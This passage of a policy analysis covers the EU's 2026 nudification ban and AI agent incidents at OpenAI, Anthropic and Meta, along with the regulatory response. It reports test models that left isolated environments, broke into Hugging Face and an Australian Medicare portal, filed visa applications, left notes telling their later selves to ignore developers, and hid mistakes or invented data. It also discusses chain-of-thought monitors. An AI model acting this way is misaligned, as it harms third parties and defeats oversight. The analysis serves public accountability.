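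Officially, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the necessary authorities, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The politicians responsible described the result differently. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari says "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while her liberal colleague Michael McNamara says he is proud that Parliament fought for the nudification ban. The Greens, who had proposed the ban, called the Omnibus as a whole an attempt at deregulation.

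### The first days of the ban

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. That day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027.

By that afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the sites together drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. A first-day count is weak evidence of how well the authorities will eventually enforce the ban, but the operators had four months' notice and most of them evidently did not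 expect enforcement action.

In late November, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium needs a new law to appoint its enforcement authority, and its parliament has not set a date for the vote, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The Next Web argues that bans aimed at apps miss the image models that anyone can publish on hosting sites such as Hugging Face. AI Forensics found that only 3% of the tools it audited there moderated their own output. The EU's text is broader than a ban on apps, since it covers any system put on the market without adequate safeguards, whatever it is called. Finding the people who upload such tools will be much harder than contacting Apple, and many of them are probably outside the EU.

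### Why the EU acted so quickly

The obvious harm partly explains why politicians took up the issue in January. Grok posted its images in public, so people could find them without a whistleblower or laboratory tests. Nudification apps had already been causing obvious harm for some time, though. In November 2025, Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* described the trouble they were causing in schools and the action that Australia's regulator had already taken against one provider. The EU had left such apps off its list of forbidden practices when it passed the AI Act in 2024. Grok made the abuse far more common and linked it to a famous company, which helps to explain the timing of the politicians' response.

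The Omnibus better explains how quickly the ban passed. McNamara told Euronews that people saw a gap in the law and that the Omnibus "was seen as an opportunity" to close it. A separate Commission proposal would have had to start from the beginning, and the AI Act itself took more than three years. The Omnibus also had to take effect by 2 August 2026, or the high-risk duties would have begun on schedule. It entered into force six days before that date. Companies that wanted the postponement needed the bill to pass on time, and the ban was part of that bill.

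Few companies were willing to defend nudification. The Omnibus offers an unusually good comparison because the same legislators, in the same months, added a ban that almost no business opposed in public and delayed high-risk duties that would have cost many businesses money. The comparison is imperfect because the high-risk duties did lack technical standards, and a badly drafted ban could also have harmed ordinary makers of image tools. The final text protects them by requiring only reasonable safeguards and leaving companies free to develop the underlying capability.

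### Whether the failed fix made a difference

The official response began before the fix failed. The Commission and Ofcom had already opened their inquiries when the company made its announcement. The 57 members of Parliament were reacting to the images when they called for a ban one day after the announcement. AI Forensics published its second set of results five days after that call, and Reuters published its test almost three weeks after it.

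The tests may still have helped the ban survive until the votes in March. If Grok had stopped producing such images everywhere in mid-January, opponents could have argued that public pressure had worked and a new prohibition was unnecessary. The tests made that argument hard to sustain. They also kept the story in the news for several more weeks, while national governments were deciding what to add to the Omnibus.

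The failed fix may also have influenced the wording of the law, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden images and expects companies to correct reported misuse, including ways around earlier safeguards. A company that announces a fix and ignores evidence that it doesn't work would risk breaching this clause. This closely matches the events of January, but the official reasons for the ban mention neither Grok nor X, and a careful drafter might have written the same clause if those events had never happened. The EU would probably have banned nudification apps in 2026 even if xAI had said nothing about its safeguards.

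## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the official response

Outsiders could not test OpenAI's statements about its experiments on unreleased models the way anyone with a Grok account could test what xAI announced in January 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in the following weeks, and outsiders learned that OpenAI had missed or set aside several warnings. The US government responded with a voluntary accord, a reporting mandate with no stated penalty and demands for documents. Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December.

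### How the break-in became public

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Three days later, an alert pointed OpenAI's security staff to the company's own models, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that those models were responsible. By then it would have been risky for OpenAI to stay silent, because Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack.

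OpenAI described its first findings as preliminary, and other AI executives soon demanded more information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he had asked OpenAI to publish the details and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

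The report came on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI let these outside groups publish under their own names, which makes their findings more credible, although they still depended on the company for access. Cruise, by contrast, had relied on a law firm to explain its conduct in 2023 and then filed the firm's report itself.

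### What OpenAI said and what emerged

The table compares OpenAI's statements and silences with what became known later.

| What OpenAI said or did not say | What emerged | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July: its tests run in a "highly isolated environment" | Models under test had been reaching the internet without permission since late May | Closest to a false claim |
| 21 July: its security team discovered the activity internally | Staff had investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue | Omission, corrected on 26 August |
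| 31 August: a reply to a member of Congress | Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests | Omission |
| Nothing about posts by its agents on a German wiki | Outside researchers published the episode on 4 September | Omission |
| Nothing about six other kinds of misbehaviour, the earliest from October 2025 | OpenAI published them on 16 September | Late disclosure |
| Nothing to the Australian government about a breach in June | The government learned of it in September | Late disclosure |

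The post that announced the escape used the phrase "highly isolated environment", which was defensible as a description of the design. But readers would have concluded that a strong barrier had failed once, in July, against an unusually capable model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had already noticed the models communicating with one another and reaching the internet, when they were supposed to do neither. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The models entered Hugging Face's systems about two weeks later.

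OpenAI wrote the July post within two days of starting its investigation, and the staff involved may not have known what colleagues had seen in May. The omission therefore looks more like haste than concealment. The company also corrected it publicly and in detail, and said it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

In its July post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately run the tests without the safeguards that customers' versions carry, to measure the most the models could do. This is a reasonable way to test a dangerous ability, since testers learn little from a model that refuses every request. But the same reason does not justify leaving the tests unwatched. In August OpenAI added that its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, had covered many training runs and most internal coding work but not these tests.

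OpenAI now says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late October it put the margin at over 30 hours. This is also a safety claim, and a fairly weak one, because the company used what it learned from the investigation to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, then tested them on the same incident. Replaying that incident cannot show how well the monitors would recognise a new one.

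OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The company's public claims about ChatGPT's safeguards could therefore have been accurate even if the same model had far fewer restraints in a test that customers could not see.

### The warnings that reached executives

OpenAI's August account partly blamed weak procedures for passing on early signs of trouble. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 September that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. That conduct is harder to explain as a procedural failure.

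*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) gives more detail from a letter in which members of Congress cited the newspaper. According to the letter, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing needed to go quickly to keep the releases on schedule.

Both accounts can be true, because the signals from the tests may never have reached the right managers while a general warning about monitoring did. But if the second account is right, OpenAI had a warning and a release date to meet, which is a different problem from having no warning. OpenAI's letter of 31 August to Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had written to it about the incident, did not mention the two employees. How serious that omission is depends on what Casar had asked. The employees'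 account comes from a newspaper, and no court has tested it.

### Disclosures that came late

Outsiders can discover an incident without the company's help, as they did with the German wiki. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and traced the posts to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could discover the incident only because the agents had left traces on a public website.

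OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September. In one, a model in training left notes telling its later self to ignore its developers' instructions, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In others, models hid mistakes, invented data or uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) judged none of the six as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The oldest case was 11 months old, and OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". No law had required it to publish these cases.

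The Australian case is worse because a government was the victim. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

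On 28 July OpenAI had written that it was finding a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials, and that it would keep notifying the owners of the affected services. Australia depended on OpenAI to learn of the Medicare breach. If OpenAI already knew about the breach on 28 July, it broke its promise for more than a month. If it discovered the breach only in September, it made the promise honestly but had failed for about three months to notice that its agent had entered a government's systems.

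### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Sabin. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

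Anthropic made its next disclosure on 8 October, when it told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that, according to an official, the model compromised no government systems. Anthropic published a report the next day that confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems affected, so the public learned which agency was involved from the government, not the company. Anthropic told the department five months after the first application. As with the Medicare breach, this counts as late disclosure, and possibly late detection.

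Similar failures at three companies suggest a common cause. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than the company expected and that the company also had things to fix internally. If the experts are right, a phrase such as "highly isolated" is harder to excuse, because it suggests the company had already taken those precautions.

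### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Constantin, the company reportedly examined their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with a researcher who was then at Redwood Research. Redwood was one of the two groups OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they never shared confidential information outside the company. Both statements could be true, because a rule on sensitive information may forbid some ways of talking to outsiders even if nobody reveals a secret. Nobody can check disappearing messages afterward, which gives a company a reason to forbid them but also makes it hard for the researchers to clear themselves.

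Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

California's whistleblower rules protect certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to particular colleagues, but not staff who talk to an independent research group. Yet outside researchers found the wiki posts, and a newspaper revealed the employees' warnings. Even if OpenAI's dismissals were justified, its remaining staff now have a strong reason to avoid talking to such groups.

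### The White House Accord

The table lists the main official responses in the United States and gives the number of days from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July to each. Counting from Hugging Face's notice would add five days to each figure.

| Date in 2026 | Official response | Days | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | White House and companies agree on government reviews of new models | 14 | Voluntary |
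| About 24 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | 34 | Binding demand for information |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 70 | Voluntary |
| 29 September | A senator blocks a bill for mandatory safety rules | 70 | None |
| 9 October | White House task force announces a duty to report incidents | 80 | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| 14 October | FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 | Binding demand for information |
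| 29 October | House Democrats write to OpenAI | 100 | None |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 | Lawsuit under older state laws |
| 3 December | White House sets dates for carrying out the accord | 135 | Voluntary |

The August agreement came quickly, but the break-in did not cause it. President Trump had ordered officials in June to write a framework for reviewing the most capable models, and they had spent two months on it (Fortune, 2026). The administration decided not to publish the result. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still asking to see it in October. A secret and voluntary framework does little to make safety claims more reliable, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it.

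The accord of 29 September has a closer connection to the incidents. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
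3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Under the first commitment, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed very probably prompted this wording, since it matches them so closely.

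On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it includes independent audits, which legislators removed from that law. But the auditors will report to each company's own board, and the signatories agreed to no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

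Deception law could still apply if a company advertised its outside audits to customers and then did not carry them out. Reuters reported on 3 December that the accord now had deadlines, with six companies agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, more than six months after OpenAI's first disclosure. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use.

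### The bill that failed the same day

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some of these promises compulsory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its terms. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to:

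- prepare safety plans
- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release
- disclose any safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours where national security is in imminent danger

The early access would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The duty to report incidents probably would have applied to the break-in.

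Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill, which did not yet have a number, by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no member objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. His objection does not show how a vote would have gone, and senators often use the procedure to put an opponent's refusal on the record.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. He was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks.

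Senate negotiators' draft had appeared two weeks earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Its powers over new models went well beyond anything California or New York had enacted, but it would displace state laws already in force, possibly including SB 53. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the morning of the accord, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

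Unlike Republicans who opposed binding rules, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that day in favour of mandatory testing before release, on national security grounds. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had just lunched with the executives, promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation.

### The October mandate and the FTC's demands

The White House took a firmer tone ten days later, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications. The president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told Axios that companies must report security incidents involving their models and fix them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* on 9 October, one day after Anthropic informed the State Department. The statement was the fastest official response to a disclosure about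 these incidents.

The task force described reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but it specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The requirement's legal force is therefore doubtful. The president can instruct federal agencies, but he generally needs a statute to punish a private company for not reporting. The directive drew questions within days (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A company might still comply out of caution, since the government buys AI services and has other ways to pressure a developer.

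On 14 October the FTC, whose chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the task force, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and details of privacy policies. Curi adds that the FTC plans to compel senior executives to testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Such a case would be difficult to build on the incidents alone, because an unreleased model has no customers. The agency would have a stronger case if it found that a company had advertised its testing as a reason to trust its products. The states that sued OpenAI the same day over ChatGPT's safety for users make a similar allegation.

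The House Democrats who wrote on 29 October had less power than the FTC. They belonged to the minority party, so they could not issue a subpoena, and their 13 November deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions was only a request. They also asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. OpenAI later said its latest pause had ended on 1 October, so the members may have been asking it to continue a pause that was already over.

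### Reporting duties in California, Europe and Australia

Several governments already had incident-reporting rules or began to plan them. The table compares these with the American proposals and the rules OpenAI wrote for itself.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; a loss of control counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
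| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| Warner's bill (blocked) | Safety or security incidents | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat |
| White House mandate | Security incidents involving its models | Immediately |
| OpenAI's own framework | Cases that its staff decide to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

California had the most directly relevant law in force, but the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold, as state officials had concluded.

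Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack. They must also record serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for a large developer is far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

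Whether Article 55 covered the July incident is less certain. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models might count as harm to property, or as a breach of data protection law if the models saw personal data. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research prototype". But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident could therefore depend on the model that played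 the smaller role.

The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, is more precise. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it could easily have met the deadline. Neither the Act nor SB 53 clearly required it to report the earlier signs in May and June, when nobody outside the company had suffered obvious damage. The 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki probably did not qualify under either law, though a regulator could have learned a good deal from them about how these agents behaved.

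Australia was responding as a victim when its government announced tighter oversight of AI on 10 November. The Dominican Republic Post's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI government breach* (2026) and Digi.no's *Australia skjerper KI-regler* (2026) both linked the decision to the breach. The announcement came about five months after the breach and six to ten weeks after OpenAI told Canberra about it, sometime in September. Information Age described a planned crackdown, so the measures were not yet binding.

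Other governments also depend on American companies for this information. At a closed meeting in Singapore in October, several countries asked OpenAI and Anthropic for greater transparency and faster reports when AI systems carry out attacks, according to *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026). They could only ask, since neither California's reporting law nor the White House mandate gives foreign governments a right to this information.

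### What OpenAI changed by itself

OpenAI changed its practices before any government required it to. It withdrew the model mainly responsible for the incidents. It also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, 28 days after the first disclosure. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of the month.

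OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the kind of test that had gone wrong. The monitors must now cover all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After a severe alert, on-call staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the default had been to let the activity continue, and staff had let a suspicious test run on. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and report when they cannot complete a task, because its investigators found that much of the trouble came from models that would not give up on impossible tasks.

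These changes did not prevent another escape. A research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that frontier training now runs with no live internet connection and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It has also begun to require a written safety case, an argument supported by evidence, before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. If OpenAI shared a safety case with an auditor, the auditor would have a specific argument and evidence to examine.

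The disclosure framework of 16 September is the change most relevant to misleading claims. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership.

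The deadline of six business days is shorter than California's, but it seems to run from when someone flags or sorts a case, not from when the incident happens. The slowest track also covers incidents such as the Medicare breach, in which an outsider most urgently needs to know. The final appeal goes to executives, although the New York Times described executives dismissing a warning. Even so, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour under the framework by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

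### Whether voluntary disclosure delayed binding rules

The companies voluntarily published incidents and made promises, and the published incidents clearly prompted officials to act. Anthropic's admission to the State Department led to the reporting mandate within a day, the accord contains a clause about models that hack other systems, and OpenAI's own report gave the states a public account to investigate. OpenAI also said it hoped its framework would inform shared standards and regulation.

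Politicians could cite the promises instead of passing a law. On 29 September, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and described no legislation he wanted. When a reporter asked Trump why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves.

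But the accord probably did not prevent a law from passing by December. The administration had opposed new AI rules long before any company promised to hire an auditor. Cruz did not cite the accord when he blocked the bill, and the dispute over state laws had already slowed the Senate talks. Technology executives were calling for regulation in mid-September, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to respond. The companies' promises probably made inaction more comfortable but did not cause it.

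The steps in the accord may also shape a later law. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". SB 53 similarly required safety frameworks that several developers had already begun to publish. A law based on the accord would at least include outside audits, but it might also let the results go only to the company's board, which is the accord's main weakness.

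Voluntary disclosure can also draw regulators' attention to the companies that practise it. OpenAI described problems with a misaligned internal model in what the newsletter thezvi called "one hell of a candid report", and took the model offline while it built new safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic later published more about their incidents than the law required, and they received the FTC's first demands. A developer that found a similar incident and kept quiet would have avoided that attention, at least until someone else found the traces. A binding duty to report would remove this advantage, which may be one reason OpenAI asked California in August to extend its reporting law to incidents during training and testing.

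## Why some exposures led to binding rules and others did not

By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. The European Union adopted its ban on nudification tools about six months after the Grok scandal began. The table compares these cases with the earlier ones and adds Google's release of an AI model in 2025 without the safety report it had promised. Each lag starts when the claim was exposed. A rule counts as binding only if it covers a whole industry, so a settlement or suspended permit that binds one company does not count.

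| Case | Misleading claim | Who exposed it | First official action | Binding rule | How strict | Later loosened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Left MCAS out of the manual and withheld a test result | Boeing, then pilots and Congress | 4 months: grounding | 25 months | Strict: disclosure duties, limits on delegation | Partly, in 2022 |
| Cruise | Did not mention that its car dragged a pedestrian | Another government agency | Days: request for the full video | 11 months | Moderate: police notices for traffic offences | Not in California; federal crash reporting loosened in 2025 |
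| Tesla | Sold "Full Self-Driving" that needs supervision | No single exposure; Tesla's own warnings contradicted the name | State inquiry in 2021 | About a year after the inquiry began | Moderate: no misleading names | No |
| Xiaomi and competitors | Advertised driver assistance as "smart driving" | A fatal crash | 18 days | 18 days | Moderate: limits on advertising and testing | No |
| Meta | Played down Instagram's effects on teenagers | Frances Haugen | 2 months: state investigation | None from Congress | Settlement binds only Meta | Too early to tell |
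| Character.AI | Allegedly presented its app as suitable for children of 12 | A mother's lawsuit | 3 months: state bill | 12 months | Modest: warnings and suicide protocols | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power | Former staff and journalists | 2 months: senators' letter | 16 months | Weak: companies write their own rules | Weakened before it passed |
| xAI | Said it had stopped Grok undressing people | Journalists and researchers | Inquiries already open | 6 months | Strict: ban, fines up to 7% of turnover | No |
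| OpenAI, 2026 | Called its tests "highly isolated" | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers | 5 weeks: Alabama's subpoena | None from Congress | Voluntary accord | Not applicable |
| Google, 2025 | Promised to report its safety tests | Journalists | None known | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A rule can follow an exposure without resulting from it. For example, California's 2024 law on traffic offences by driverless cars does not deal with what operators tell regulators. The list also over-represents famous cases, because few people write about exposures that officials ignored. Ten cases are too few to separate four explanations statistically, since four factors that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, but the cases can still show where an explanation fails.

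### Visible harm to identifiable people

Several cases fit the explanation that governments act when the public can see who got hurt. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people before Congress changed the certification rules. Three students died before China restricted the advertising of driver assistance, and the mother of a 14-year-old who died campaigned for California's chatbot law. Nobody could name a person hurt by Google's missing report. The AI agents of 2026 mostly broke into the systems of companies and public agencies.

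Two cases count against the explanation that exposures lead to binding rules when the public has been harmed. OpenAI's broken promise about computing power injured no member of the public, yet California passed SB 53 sixteen months after the exposure. Meta's critics could point to many harmed teenagers, but Congress did not pass the Kids Online Safety Act.

Harm does more to explain how strict a rule is. The EU's ban followed sexual abuse and the aviation act followed mass death, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them. Even great harm may not be enough to prompt action at first, since the FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

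### Proof that the company knew

Internal documents showed what both Boeing and Meta knew, but Congress passed a law after Boeing's concealment and not after Meta's. China's ministry acted against an advertising term without evidence that carmakers knew drivers misunderstood it. A company can break the EU's ban without intending anyone to make nude images.

Proof that a company knew its safety claims were misleading therefore does not reliably predict whether a new rule will follow. It matters more in court, where prosecutors and attorneys general must show what a company did and where evidence of deliberate concealment raises the likely penalty. It also helps legislators decide what a rule should require, as with the disclosure duties in the aviation act.

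### An authority or a draft law already in place

Officials responded fastest when they did not need new powers. California could suspend Cruise's permit, and every new car model needed approval from China's ministry. The EU could add a ban to a bill already moving through its legislature. California's legislators had SB 1047 to work from when they wrote SB 53.

Legal authority is less useful if an agency has to win a case before it can act, which is one reason the Tesla case took so long. A draft bill can also fail despite strong support, as the Kids Online Safety Act did. When the second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, Congress had no draft ready and had just passed a law that loosened oversight of aircraft manufacturers.

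### Weak organised opposition

The EU's Digital Omnibus is the best evidence that opposition matters. Legislators banned nudification, which few companies would defend, but postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems that many companies disliked. The Kids Online Safety Act had powerful opponents and failed.

Boeing is the main counterexample. It could not prevent the 2020 act despite its long experience of lobbying and a workforce that members of Congress wanted to protect. Two years later, when the public was paying less attention, it won an exemption from the act's deadline for cockpit alerts. Lobbying therefore seems to be less effective when more voters are paying attention.

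Opposition also depends on what a bill would require, so this explanation is partly circular. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) approved an earlier version of SB 53 by ten votes to none. Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, including by keeping companies' assessments of internally used models from the public. Opposition can therefore weaken a law without blocking it, and counting only whether a law passed misses that effect.

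The combination of an available legal power or draft rule and temporarily weak opposition fits more of the cases than the amount of harm or the strength of the proof does. The Boeing case, which involved by far the most deaths, fits this pattern badly.

### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing any information about safety testing.

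Nine days later, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". Journalists did not accept this explanation, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google appeared to have broken promises to the US government and at international summits. About three weeks after the release, Google published a model card, a six-page summary of how it had built and tested the model. It published a longer report in late June.

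On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that PauseAI had organised. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, check its models. TIME established that the institute had received the model only after its release, too late for its tests to affect the decision to release it. Google's answer was accurate but left out the timing.

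The British government does not appear to have taken any public action against Google over the letter, and it had no obvious means of doing so. The commitments carried no penalty. Ministers had promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the time of the letter. The signatories wrote as individuals, so they could not compel Google to answer. The institute could have said publicly when it received the model, but it relied on developers' goodwill for access, so it had a reason not to embarrass Google.

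This case is strong evidence against proof of knowledge as an explanation, because the response was weak even though nobody needed a hidden document to show that Google knew whether it had published a report. The other three explanations all predict the weak response, since there was no victim, no law or bill to use, and a wealthy company on the other side. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier one.

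SB 53 now covers much of this gap. A large developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a model, and the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so calling a public release "experimental" would not postpone the duty. Google's conduct may not have influenced this requirement, though, since Senator Wiener credited it to California's working group.

### Lobbying and election spending

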